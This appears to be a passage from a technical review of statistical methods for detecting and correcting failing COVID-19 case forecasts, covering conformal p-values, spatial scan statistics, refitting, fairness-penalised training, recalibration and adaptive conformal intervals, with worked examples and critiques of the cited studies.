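A single county with a rank of 0.98 means little, since about 60 of 3,140 counties would rank that high by chance. Ali and colleagues therefore combine the ranks of all counties in a region $R$, such as a state. They calculate each rank using only calibration errors from the same region, so a state where forecasts have always been poor does not count as newly failing. The p-value for the region is

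$$p(R) = 2 \times \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} (1 - \pi_j),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of counties in it.

The factor of 2 guarantees a valid p-value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another. The average of dependent p-values is not always a valid p-value, but twice the average is always valid, however strong the dependence. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) notes that no smaller factor works in general.

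This test can detect a region where nearly every forecast has become terrible, but not one where most have become somewhat worse. Suppose 50 counties in a region all have a rank of 0.9. If they were independent, an average that high would be almost ten standard deviations above the expected 0.5. But the region's p-value is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which most people would not consider evidence of a problem. The average rank would have to reach 0.975 for a p-value of 0.05, however many counties the region had.

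### Limiting false alarms across regions

With many regions, some will have low p-values by luck. Ali and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged regions where nothing has changed:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{regions flagged wrongly}}{\max(\text{regions flagged},\, 1)}\right].$$

Their Algorithm 1 uses a standard procedure for this. It sorts the $N$ regional p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $l$ where the p-value is at most $l\alpha/N$, and flags every region up to that position. Here $\alpha$ is the highest false discovery rate the user will accept.

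If five regions have p-values of 0.004, 0.019, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three regions. If the regions overlap, their p-values depend on one another, so the algorithm divides each limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is 2.28 for five regions. Only the region at 0.004 is then flagged.

Together with the factor of 2, this makes the test very cautious. A state has about 63 counties on average, so one week of calibration data provides about 63 old errors per state. Even if every new error in a state is larger than all 63, the state's p-value is still about 1/64, or 0.016. With 50 states and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the limit at position $l$ is $0.001\,l$, so about 16 states would have to fail this badly before the algorithm flagged any of them. Sixteen weeks of calibration data would be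 enough to flag a single such state, but the older errors would come from a different stage of the epidemic. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can be too conservative to detect failures, and they did not use it in their COVID-19 experiment.

Algorithm 1 also treats each week separately. If nothing ever changes, it will wrongly flag something in up to 5% of weeks, or up to two or three times a year. A user who waits for the first alarm will then act on a false one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that any monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100% for such a user, even if the first alarm takes 10,000 weeks on average.

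They propose limiting the false discovery rate divided by the expected time spent monitoring. With a limit of 0.001 per week, anyone who expects to monitor for at most 50 weeks has a false discovery rate of at most 5%, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. Their procedures do this by accumulating evidence in each data stream from week to week. Ali and colleagues list a truly sequential version of their own method as future work.

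### Searching for the single worst region

Finding the worst region, for example to refit the model there, is sometimes more useful than having a list with few false alarms. Failures also don't have to follow state borders. Algorithm 2 therefore searches a large collection of overlapping regions, such as circles of every size around every county.

It converts each county's rank to a z-score, $z_j = \Phi^{-1}(\pi_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A rank of 0.5 becomes 0, a rank of 0.84 becomes 1, and a rank of 0.999 becomes about 3. If nothing has changed, the z-scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algorithm then returns the region with the highest value of

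$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt{|R|}}\sum_{j\in R} z_j}_{Z_R} \;-\; C\sigma\sqrt{d\,\log\frac{e\,n}{\max(|R|,\,d)}}.$$

The term $Z_R$ measures the evidence of failure. The rest is a penalty, which is larger for small regions. Here $n$ is the number of counties, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the z-scores, and $C$ is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the collection of regions is. It is the size of the largest set of points for which every subset can be picked out by some region in the collection. For circles on a map, $d$ is 3.

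The table shows three regions in a country with 3,140 counties, with $C$ and $\sigma$ both set to 1.

| Region | Average z-score | $Z_R$ | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 county | 3 | 3.0 | 4.9 | −1.9 |
| 25 counties | 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 785 counties | 0.15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The largest region has the highest score, although its average z-score of 0.15 corresponds to a rank of only about 0.56. Chance deviations largely cancel out over 785 independent counties, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.036, and 0.15 is more than four times that. The county with a z-score of 3 has the lowest score, because about four of 3,140 counties would reach 3 by chance. Mild but widespread failure can therefore be much stronger evidence of a change than one large error in a single county.

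The penalty is needed because a map contains far more small regions than large ones. Walther (2010), in *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics*, explains that if one threshold applied to all sizes, chance results in tiny regions would set it, and the search would miss large regions with moderately elevated values. The largest of 3,140 independent standard normal values is typically about 3.5, but the largest of eight is only about 1.4. Walther therefore groups regions by size and gives each group its own threshold.

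A weakness of the penalty is that the theory guarantees a suitable constant $C$ exists but doesn't give its value. In the table, any $C$ below about 0.53 would make the 25-county region rank as the worst. The choice of $C$ could therefore decide whether a health department that sends help to the worst region sends it to 25 counties or to a quarter of the country.

Algorithm 2 also returns a region every week, even if nothing is wrong. Unlike Algorithm 1, it ranks each county against calibration errors from the whole country, so it can keep returning a region where the model has always done worse than elsewhere. Most models do worse relative to the baseline in small counties, so it could keep returning a cluster of rural counties even if nothing there had changed recently. A user would need to compare the region with its past before concluding that something new had happened.

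### When can the scan recover the right region?

Ali and colleagues measure success by recovery error, which is the number of misclassified counties (failing ones missed plus healthy ones included) divided by the number of failing counties. If 100 counties are failing and the method returns 90 of them along with 20 healthy ones, the recovery error is (10 + 20)/100, or 0.3.

Their first theorem gives an upper limit. Let $k$ be the number of failing counties and $\mu$ their average z-score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the recovery error is below

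$$C'\,\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{k\,\mu^2}\left[\log\frac{n\,\mu^2}{d\,\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{d}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right],$$

where $C'$ is another unspecified constant. Apart from the slowly changing logarithms, doubling the number of failing counties halves this limit, and doubling $\mu$ cuts it to a quarter. More flexible regions raise it, because the search has more ways to be fooled. The algorithm does not need to know $k$ or $\mu$ in advance.

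The theorem assumes that exactly one region is failing, that it covers at most half of the counties, and that it is one of the regions searched. Every county inside the region must have the same expected z-score $\mu$, and every county outside it must have an expected z-score of 0. The noise must be normally distributed, independent between counties and of known size. The failure must also be large enough to detect, meaning $d\sigma^2/\mu^2$ must not be much bigger than $k$.

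A second theorem shows that no other method could do much better in the worst case. For some collection of regions of similar flexibility, every possible method has at least a one in four chance of an error of about the same size, up to a constant. The two theorems match when $\mu/\sigma$ is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(n/k)}{k}}.$$

Below this level, no method can reliably recover the region in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the threshold for 3,140 counties and a $d$ of 3 is an average z-score of 0.76 if 25 counties are failing and 0.07 if 785 are. When failing counties have z-scores well above 4, a scan is unnecessary because they can be found by picking the counties with the highest z-scores.

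The lower limit applies to an artificial collection of regions designed to be difficult, so a method tailored to a real map might still beat Algorithm 2. It matters more that case forecasts may not meet the assumptions, because a new variant may affect several separate regions in the same month and hit some counties in each far harder than others.

### What the method found in 2021

For the COVID-19 experiment, Ali and colleagues used weekly data on 3,140 counties from Rosenfeld and Tibshirani's group at Carnegie Mellon University. They forecast one week ahead from three signals, each averaged over the previous seven days:

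- reported cases per 100,000 people
- visits to doctors for COVID-like symptoms
- the number of people who reported in a Facebook survey that they had seen such symptoms in their county

They describe the quantity they forecast both as the share of people testing positive and as the share who actually had COVID-19. Nobody measured the share who had COVID-19 for every county and week, so the scores must depend on testing.

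Each search used four consecutive weeks of data. The researchers fitted a linear model to the first two weeks, forecast the third to obtain calibration errors, and forecast the fourth to obtain the errors to rank. An error was therefore "unusual" relative to the week before. The candidate regions were circles around each county's position that contained at most 785 counties, a quarter of the total, which allows up to 2.5 million circles.

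The paper maps the worst region on four dates. On 22 and 29 January 2021, when the winter wave was severe, the region seemed to follow the virus across the country. On 16 April, it contained all of Michigan, where cases had suddenly risen. The last map shows a region that includes Arkansas and Missouri, two of the states hit hardest at the start of the Delta wave. For comparison, the researchers mapped the individual counties with the highest scores. In April, these included only some of Michigan's counties, along with others scattered across the country.

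The last map is dated 30 August, but the researchers say the study covered 34 weeks from January to the beginning of August. The date may be a mistake for 30 July, which falls within that period and was a Friday, like the dates on the other three maps. 30 August was a Monday. If so, the method identified the two states a month earlier than the date on the map.

The maps are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the method works. There are only four, and the researchers compared them with known outbreaks by eye, without testing whether the errors in each region were larger than chance would explain. The circles may also be much bigger than the outbreaks. Michigan has 83 counties, so a circle of several hundred counties could include the whole state even if the worst forecasts were elsewhere.

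The score is another problem. Ali and colleagues divided each forecast's error by the error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous week's value:

$$s = \frac{|\text{observed} - \text{forecast}|}{|\text{observed} - \text{previous week}|}.$$

If one county's rate goes from 100 to 101 and the model forecast 110, its score is 9/1, or 9. If another county's rate goes from 100 to 300 and the model forecast 200, its score is 100/200, or 0.5. The first county looks far worse, although the model's error was about eleven times as large in the second. A high score means that the model did worse than the naive forecast, but not necessarily that it missed a surge. If a county reports the same value twice in a row, the score is undefined or infinite. The maps are coloured by case rates instead of forecast errors, so they can't show how well the regions matched the places where forecasts missed the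 most cases.

### When neighbouring counties fail together

The result in the example with 785 mildly failing counties depends heavily on the counties being independent. If the z-scores of any two counties have a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because the same weather, holiday or variant affects both, the standard deviation of $Z_R$ rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1 + 24 \times 0.05}$, or 1.5, for 25 counties and to 6.3 for 785. Correlated rows inflate the standard errors in the fairness audit in the same way. The large region's $Z_R$ of 4.2 is then less than one standard deviation above zero, which is an ordinary result, while the smaller region's 5.0 is more than three standard deviations above zero. Even this weak correlation makes the large region, which the search picked, the less convincing of the two.

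Epidemiologists know this problem from earlier spatial scans, which look for disease clusters instead of forecast errors. Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, describe the classic version, which Martin Kulldorff introduced in 1997. For a region with $a$ cases among $A$ people, and $b$ cases among the $B$ people in the rest of the country, it calculates

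$$\left(\frac{a}{A}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{b}.$$

It then takes the highest value over all the regions and compares it with the highest values in simulated data, where each person has the same risk and places are independent. This comparison gives a p-value for the region with the highest value, which Algorithm 2 does not provide.

Loh and Zhu simulated data with no real clusters but with extra variation that neighbouring counties shared. At a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the classic scan gave false alarms in up to 80% of simulations. The scan also raised alarms too often to be useful when they applied it to nine years of chickenpox reports from 22 regions of France. It found a cluster in 113 of 117 four-week periods, and in 108 of these the p-value was 0.001 or less.

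They estimate the correlation from periods without clusters and build it into the simulations. After this correction, only two of the 117 periods had a p-value of 0.05 or less. In simulations, the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but some excess remained because it is hard to estimate how far the correlation extends from a few dozen places. *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (2019) instead removes the correlation before the scan. It also found that correlation makes the classic scan miss more true clusters as well as raise more false alarms.

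Forecasters could do the same for Algorithm 2 by simulating z-scores with realistic correlation, running the search on each simulated map, and counting how often chance alone produces a score as high as the real one. Ali and colleagues did not do this for their COVID-19 maps.

Algorithm 1 has a related problem because it requires old and new errors to be exchangeable. Its factor of 2 protects against dependence between ranks but does not remove this requirement. When all the calibration errors come from one week and all the new ones from another, anything that affects a whole state in one of those weeks breaks exchangeability. The 63 counties then provide closer to one comparison than 63. The correction for overlapping regions does not help, since it assumes that each regional p-value is valid by itself.

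A scan for clusters of cases also looks for something different from a scan for forecast errors. If a model predicts a surge in Ohio that never comes, Ohio has no cluster of cases but a large forecast error. One could adapt the older method by using a forecast as the expected number of cases. *Semantic Scan* (2016) notes that spatial scans already use expected counts from analyses of past data as well as from population figures. The adapted scan would look for places where cases exceed the forecast, while Ali and colleagues' score also reacts to forecasts that are too high.

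### Is it the model or the data?

A high score shows that forecasts and reported cases disagree, but the cause may be the reported data rather than the forecast. When a state releases a backlog or changes its case definition, errors jump in all its counties in the same week, and a scan for compact groups of failing counties is especially likely to detect that pattern. The shape of the region can help identify the cause, because an epidemic usually spreads across state borders while a reporting change stops at them. But circular scan regions don't follow state borders closely, so someone has to look at the individual counties.

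Feng and colleagues recommend investigating the cause after every alarm. Errors can grow because the inputs have moved outside their usual range or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. If doctor visits suddenly double, the model may be extrapolating beyond its training data. If visits are unchanged but cases double, the relationship between the two has shifted. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates part of this investigation. It first looks for a subgroup for which the model's performance has dropped unacceptably, then tests whether changes in particular variables explain the drop.

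*Detecting COVID-19 Clusters at High Spatiotemporal Resolution* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the daily scans for clusters of COVID-19 that New York City's health department began in June 2020. A scan of case counts alone could not have distinguished more infections from more testing, so the department calculated the expected number of cases in each census tract from the number of people tested there, the citywide trend in positive tests, and a constant for places with consistently high rates. It also left out the latest three days, for which few results had arrived.

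They used recurrence intervals to account for repeating the scan every day. A recurrence interval of 55 days means that chance alone would produce a cluster at least this strong about once every 55 days. By the end of July, staff had tried to investigate more than 65 clusters, and two had led to public health action. One had a recurrence interval of 55 days and helped the city choose an area for extra testing. The other had only six patients and a recurrence interval of one day, so it was not statistically unusual, but interviews revealed that two of the patients had been at the same gathering.

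A strict threshold would have removed many false alarms, but also this real one. Greene and colleagues conclude that decisions about when and where to act on a cluster can't be fully automated. The same caution makes sense for forecast errors, because a false alarm does little harm if it only prompts someone to check the data, but much more if it automatically changes the forecast.

### Waiting for the outcome

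A search for failing regions can only use errors that are already known. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that the error of a forecast $h$ periods ahead becomes available only $h$ periods after the forecast is released. For example, a four-week-ahead Hub forecast submitted on Monday 28 June 2021, as the Delta wave was beginning, was for the week ending on Saturday 24 July. Before anyone could score it, the team would have submitted three more weekly forecasts, possibly with the same flaw. Late reports and revisions add to the delay.

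How much this matters depends on how long errors last. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, a study of how to adjust prediction intervals when outcomes arrive late, compare the delay $\tau$ with the time $L$ over which past errors remain informative:

$$r = \tau / L.$$

Suppose a county's errors in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades by the same factor each week. After four weeks it is still 0.41, so a four-week-old error still helps to estimate today's. If the correlation starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.03 after four weeks, and an alarm based on an error that old gives almost no information about the present. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio explained performance well when the correlation faded steadily like this. It explained less when large errors came in bursts or when the process switched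 between distinct states. Epidemic waves resemble these two cases at least as much as the steady one.

Forecasters can shorten the wait by monitoring something available sooner. Feng and colleagues suggest this for hospital models, where errors in predicting five-day survival might be an early sign of trouble with 30-day predictions. Forecasters of COVID-19 cases can likewise monitor one-week errors, as Ali and colleagues did, or track the model's inputs, which doesn't require any outcomes. Both give only indirect evidence about four-week forecasts. If a new variant is already spreading fast, one-week forecasts will probably start to fail as well. But a model can forecast the next week accurately and still miss a peak three weeks away.

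## Do refitting and recalibration reduce the errors?

Refitting and recalibration help a little, mostly when the epidemic isn't changing direction. In the most direct test on US county data, refitting models to the places where they were failing lowered the typical error by less than 1% at best, and often raised it. Recalibration, which corrects a forecast's stated uncertainty without changing the model, has clearly improved influenza forecasts and raised the coverage of COVID-19 death forecasts. But it is based on past errors, so its corrections tend to come late when a wave begins or ends.

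### Refitting models to failing regions

Ali and colleagues tested four ways of using the failing regions their search found. All four start from simple regression models, each fitted only to the counties in one region.

The pure local strategy forecasts each county with the model of the nearest region. Averaging takes the plain mean of all the models' forecasts. Stacking takes a weighted mean, with the weights that would have worked best on the latest data. The shared-strength strategy fits one model for the whole country but pulls it towards the regional ones. It chooses an intercept $a$ and coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

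$$\sum_{\ell} \left|y_\ell - a - x_\ell^{\top}\beta\right| + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \beta - \hat\beta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $y_\ell$ is the outcome in county $\ell$, $x_\ell$ holds the county's signals from the week before, and $\hat\beta_j$ are the coefficients of regional model $j$. With $\lambda$ near zero, this is an ordinary national model. With a large $\lambda$, the coefficients approach the average of the regional ones.

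The researchers worked in blocks of four weeks. For stacking, they fitted the models on the step from week 1 to week 2, chose the weights on the step from week 2 to week 3, and scored the forecasts for week 4. They stacked models of five regions at a time, plus a sixth model of all counties. For comparison, they also trained models on the counties with the highest individual error scores, on randomly chosen counties, and on the whole country.

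### Less than 1% better

The error measure is the median, over counties and weeks, of the score used to find failing regions. The single national model scored 0.791, meaning that in the typical case its error was about 79% of the error from repeating last week's value. The table shows the scores of the other methods.

| Counties used for training | Averaging | Stacking | Shared strength | Pure local |
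|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions, up to 785 counties | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.786 |
| Failing regions, up to 628 counties | 0.796 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| Failing regions, up to 523 counties | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.807 | 0.834 |
| Individually hardest counties, up to 785 | 0.823 | 0.881 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
| Random counties, up to 785 | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.811 | 0.818 |

With the largest regions, three of the four strategies slightly beat the national model. If a forecast that repeated last week's count were off by 100 cases, the national model would be off by 79.1 and the best strategy by 78.6. With smaller regions, the national model did as well or better. Purely local forecasts worsened most, probably because each model was trained on fewer counties.

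Training on the individually hardest counties did much worse under averaging and stacking. A county can score very high just because its cases barely changed, so a list of the highest scores is very noisy, whereas neighbouring counties at least tend to share an epidemic.

The small differences at the top of the table may be noise too. The researchers give no margins of error, and four-week blocks in a 34-week study leave only eight weeks to score. With regions of up to 628 counties, dropping the size penalty from the search for failing regions improved stacking from 0.793 to 0.786, even though the search needs that penalty in theory.

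The median is also a strange way to judge a repair, because a method could fix the worst failures in the country without changing it. For example, five counties might have error ratios of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 2 and 5. If refitting halves the error in the two worst counties, their ratios fall to 1 and 2.5, but the median is still 0.8.

### Regions chosen with hindsight

The test also gave the regional models information that no forecaster could have had at the time. If the indices in the paper are right, forecasts for week 4 used regions that the search had found from the errors of weeks 4 to 8. This information showed where forecasts would go wrong but not how many cases to expect, because the models were trained only on earlier case data. Ali and colleagues point out that in practice forecasters could choose regions using prior knowledge and additional data, but they did not test this on COVID-19.

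Advance knowledge of where forecasts would fail should have given a large advantage over the national model, so a gain of under 1% is disappointing. The comparison with the hardest counties is fairer because that method also used hindsight.

The researchers also compared errors within the failing regions, where the refitted models did better than the national one. This would be expected even if refitting were useless. When two equally good forecasters make partly independent errors, one will usually look better in the counties where the other did worst. A fair test would pick the regions from one week's errors and compare the models on a later week.

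### When is a correction worth making?

Refitting has a cost, because the search may pick the wrong region or mistake noise for a failure. Ali and colleagues analyse this in a simplified setting, where forecasts in $k$ failing counties are off by $\mu$ on average and random noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. "Refitting" here means finding the region and adding its average error to the forecasts. Leaving the model alone costs a total squared error of $k\mu^2$. Refitting costs at most about

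$$\sigma^2 d\,\log\frac{n\mu^2}{d\sigma^2},$$

up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of counties and $d$ measures how flexible the regions are, as in the search itself.

Consider an example with 3,140 counties, 25 of them failing, circular regions ($d = 3$) and noise of 1, ignoring the constant. If forecasts in the failing counties are off by 2, the total squared error is 100 when the model is left alone and about 25 when it is refitted. If they are off by only 0.5, the error is about 6 when the model is left alone and could be 17 when it is refitted. Roughly, a failure is worth correcting only if it is large enough to find reliably.

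But this calculation concerns past errors, and correcting them helps a forecaster only if the model would keep failing in the same way. Ali and colleagues got clearer gains on a task where the failures did persist, estimating wealth from satellite images of 23 countries. They trained a neural network without any images from Cameroon, Ghana, Malawi and Zimbabwe, then searched for the kinds of image on which it failed and added more of them to the training data. In the best case, the mean squared error fell from 0.259 to 0.209, compared with 0.227 when they added random images instead. Satellite images of a country change little in a month, so the new data stayed relevant, whereas a county where COVID-19 cases were doubling last month may be past its peak by the time someone has refitted the model.

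### Training for equal errors

One can also change how a model learns, so that its errors become more equal across population groups. DemOpts, the training method by Awasthi and colleagues, does this by adding a penalty to the loss. During training, a regression estimates how the loss $L$ depends on the share $D_j$ of each racial or ethnic group in a county. If the coefficient $\beta_j$ for a group is statistically significant, the loss increases:

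$$L_{\text{adj}} = L\left(1 + \sum_j \mathbf{1}(p_j < 0.005)\,|\beta_j|\,D_j\right).$$

For example, if the only significant coefficient is 0.5, for the Hispanic share, the loss in a county that is 40% Hispanic counts 1.2 times as much. Because the formula uses the absolute value of $\beta_j$, training can shrink the penalty either by reducing errors where they are unusually large or by increasing them where they are unusually small.

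The researchers applied this to a neural network that forecast daily cases up to 50 days ahead, using data from March to November 2020. They labelled each of 3,084 counties by its largest group and measured pinball loss per 1,000 residents.

| Largest group | Counties | Ordinary training | DemOpts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.48 | 1.74 | 261% |
| Black | 127 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 69% |
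| Hispanic | 126 | 2.78 | 3.60 | 29% |
| White | 2,825 | 2.55 | 3.19 | 25% |

Error parity improved by the usual measures. The number of pairs of groups with significantly different errors fell from four of six to two. The loss in mostly Asian counties rose from 19% to 55% of the loss in mostly White counties, and the loss in mostly Black counties rose from 24% to 32% of it.

But forecasts got worse for every group. Errors became more equal because they rose fastest where they had been smallest, which Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge, although they call the overall increase slight. Mostly Hispanic counties were the only ones that started with a larger average error than mostly White counties. Their error grew, and its ratio to the error in mostly White counties rose from 1.09 to 1.13. (Another table in the paper contradicts these averages, giving Hispanic counties a slightly smaller error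 than White ones under DemOpts.) The lack of a significant difference for mostly Asian counties is also weak evidence that their errors now match those of other groups, because there are only six such counties.

One of the three rival methods in the study worsened forecasts less. It made the errors in Hispanic and White counties almost equal, at 2.95 and 2.96, and slightly reduced the errors in Asian and Black counties. But it too evened out the errors by making forecasts worse in Hispanic counties (by 6%) and White counties (by 16%).

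These results don't show that making forecasts fairer always makes them less accurate. The penalty changed only how the network learned, not the case and mobility data it learned from. Part of the original gap may also have come from where the epidemic was worst that autumn, and making forecasts worse elsewhere doesn't correct for that.

### Recalibration from earlier seasons

If a model's forecasts are too confident in a consistent way, one can correct the probabilities and leave the model alone. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, present a method that needs only past forecasts and their outcomes. For each past forecast, they look up the probability it gave to values at or below the one that later occurred. For a calibrated model, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $G(p)$ be the share of them that are at most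 $p$, and let $F(y)$ be the next forecast's probability of $y$ cases or fewer. The corrected forecast is

$$F^*(y) = G(F(y)).$$

Suppose only 90% of past outcomes were below the model's 0.975 quantile. If that quantile is 1,600 cases in the next forecast, the corrected forecast uses 1,600 as its 0.9 quantile and has a higher 0.975 quantile. For the Hub's case forecasts, one would have to guess how much higher, because their seven quantiles don't describe the tail beyond 0.975.

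The researchers also prove how much the correction can gain. If $g$ is the density of those past probabilities, and later forecasts have the same pattern of errors, the average logarithmic score improves by

$$\int_0^1 g(p)\log g(p)\,dp.$$

In the US evaluation of case forecasts, no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes. If a model with 36% coverage has its misses spread evenly over the rest of the distribution, the gain from recalibration is 0.04, so the corrected forecast gives about 4% more probability to the outcome that occurs. The gain would be larger if many outcomes were far out in the tails.

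Rumack and colleagues tested the method on 27 influenza models over nine seasons. They combined two estimates of $G$ with the option of no correction, to avoid overreacting to a small sample. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved almost every model, on average by about as much as shortening the forecast horizon by a week. The gain for an ensemble of the 27 models was smaller, equivalent to shortening the horizon by about two days. The ensemble did better when they recalibrated it after combining the models than when they recalibrated each model first.

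This is strong evidence that recalibration works for influenza, though the test was somewhat generous because the researchers corrected each season's forecasts using all the other seasons, including later ones. The direction of the errors usually changes at the peak, so they corrected each forecast using forecasts from within three weeks of the same date in other seasons. The simpler of their two estimates needed forecasts from two seasons to be useful, and the other needed four.

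If there are no earlier seasons to learn from, as with COVID-19 in 2020, recalibration can use the latest weeks, but the correction may then go in the wrong direction at a turning point. Suppose a model forecasts a median of 1,000 cases for next week and a 0.9 quantile of 1,400. During the recent rise, half of all outcomes were above the model's 0.9 quantile, so recalibration raises the median to 1,400. If cases have just peaked and fall to 800, the median's error grows from 200 to 600. Giving more weight to recently successful models failed for the same reason in the Delta wave.

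Calibration changed during the pandemic in England. *Evaluating the use of social contact data to produce age-specific short-term forecasts* found that a model based on a survey of people's contacts was best calibrated around Christmas 2020 and during the lockdown that followed. Around Christmas, its 90% intervals for infections contained more than 80% of the later values at every horizon. Across all periods, the share was below 75% even one week ahead. A correction that suited the whole pandemic period would have made the Christmas intervals too wide and left others too narrow.

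Rumack and colleagues suggest learning separate corrections for rising and falling cases, but expect this to be difficult because it can take weeks to recognize a peak. If a model's errors change slowly, it may be enough to learn the correction from only its most recent forecasts. They cite *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models* (2022), by Picard and Osthus, as an example of this working for COVID-19.

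### Widening the interval after a miss

A different approach is to adjust the intervals continually as outcomes arrive. The best-known version is adaptive conformal inference. It takes a collection of recent errors and makes the next interval wide enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of them. After each outcome, it updates the setting:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

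Here $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside.

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.032, one miss lowers the setting from 0.1 to 0.071, so the next interval is wide enough to cover 92.9% of recent errors. Each success raises the setting by 0.0032, so nine successes cancel one miss. Four misses in a row would push the setting below zero. The interval would then have to cover more than 100% of recent errors, so the method makes it infinitely wide.

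Intervals adjust too slowly to a surge if the step size is small and fluctuate in quiet periods if it is large. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run eight versions with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. They take a weighted average of the eight settings, giving more weight to the versions that have recently done best.

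One test used a regression to forecast reported cases in US counties one week ahead from past cases and a Facebook survey. The results cover four large urban counties with complete data. The adaptive intervals contained the reported value close to 90% of the time, which was the target. With a fixed setting, that share swung widely in some counties and was consistently off target in others.

The coverage is an average over 200 days, so a 90% target allows 20 misses, and all 20 could come in a row at the start of a wave. The interval for each day also used errors from the day before, although the regression had made its forecast a week earlier. This gave the method an advantage, because anyone who published the interval together with the forecast would have had to use older errors.

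The shape of the intervals is a bigger problem. Like Ali and colleagues, Gibbs and Candès divided the model's error by that of a naive forecast. Suppose a county had 1,000 cases last week, the model forecasts 1,200, and the method accepts any count for which this ratio is at most 2. It would then accept every count except those between 800 and 1,067. A count of 1,000 is rejected because the naive forecast of 1,000 would be perfect, while a count of a million is accepted because both forecasts would be about equally wrong.

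So the "interval" leaves out the counts closest to last week's and has no upper limit. With a setting of 0.1, this happens whenever the model did worse than the naive forecast in more than a tenth of counties, which was probably common. The results show how often these sets contained the outcome, but not their size, so they support the claim that the update rule can reach its target but are very weak evidence that it gives health officials a useful range.

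In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied supply-chain models that should have included the right answer in their lists of options 90% of the time. After the pandemic began, this coverage fell by 0.1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Adaptive conformal inference restored the average coverage but made the lists much less informative. Retraining recovered about 19 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

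### Predicting the next error

Adaptive conformal inference can't respond to a surge until it has missed. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, try to get ahead of the misses by forecasting the errors themselves. Their method borrows from the controllers that keep machines at a set speed or temperature. Its basic rule adjusts the error allowance $q_t$ directly, in cases or deaths:

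$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha).$$

They usually set $\eta$ to a tenth of the largest recent error. If that error was 1,000 deaths and the intervals should contain 80% of outcomes, a miss widens the allowance by 80 deaths and a success narrows it by 20. Widening it by 1,000 would take 13 misses in a row, so this rule alone is far too slow for an epidemic wave.

The method therefore adds two parts. One keeps a running total of misses and corrects more strongly as the total moves away from its target. The other, called a scorecaster, predicts how large the next error will be. For COVID-19, the researchers trained it on past forecasts, cases and deaths in all 50 states.

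The researchers tested the method on the Hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, deaths fell outside the ensemble's 80% intervals eight times. They fell outside the corrected intervals three times, so coverage rose from 20% to 70%. The researchers attribute the improvement to information from other states, most of which had their winter waves at about the same time. If forecasts were already too low in those states, the scorecaster could raise the upper limit for California.

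This is the most encouraging result for any of these methods, because it shows an improvement during a surge instead of over a whole year. But the example covers only one state and one wave, though the researchers report similar improvements in other states. They also chose some of the method's constants by rule of thumb. The forecasts were of deaths, and a scorecaster for case forecasts would lack the early warning that reported cases give of deaths, though it could still learn from places where a wave started earlier. The CDC has since helped fund further research on controlling intervals, including *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (2024).

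### Four misses in a row

Adaptive methods come with a mathematical guarantee that sounds stronger than it is. For adaptive conformal inference, adding up the updates over $T$ periods gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma\,T}.$$

The setting can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the setting rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the setting falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and the average miss rate approaches its target. This holds for any model, however bad, and for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent designed to defeat the method.

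But the formula depends only on the total number of misses, not on when they happen. The US evaluation of case forecasts covered about 74 weeks, in which 95% coverage allows about four misses. Suppose a state uses weekly 95% intervals with a step size of 0.05, and the first 50 weeks are quiet enough that every interval contains the later count. The setting then rises from 0.05 to 0.175, which leaves the intervals only wide enough for 82.5% of recent errors.

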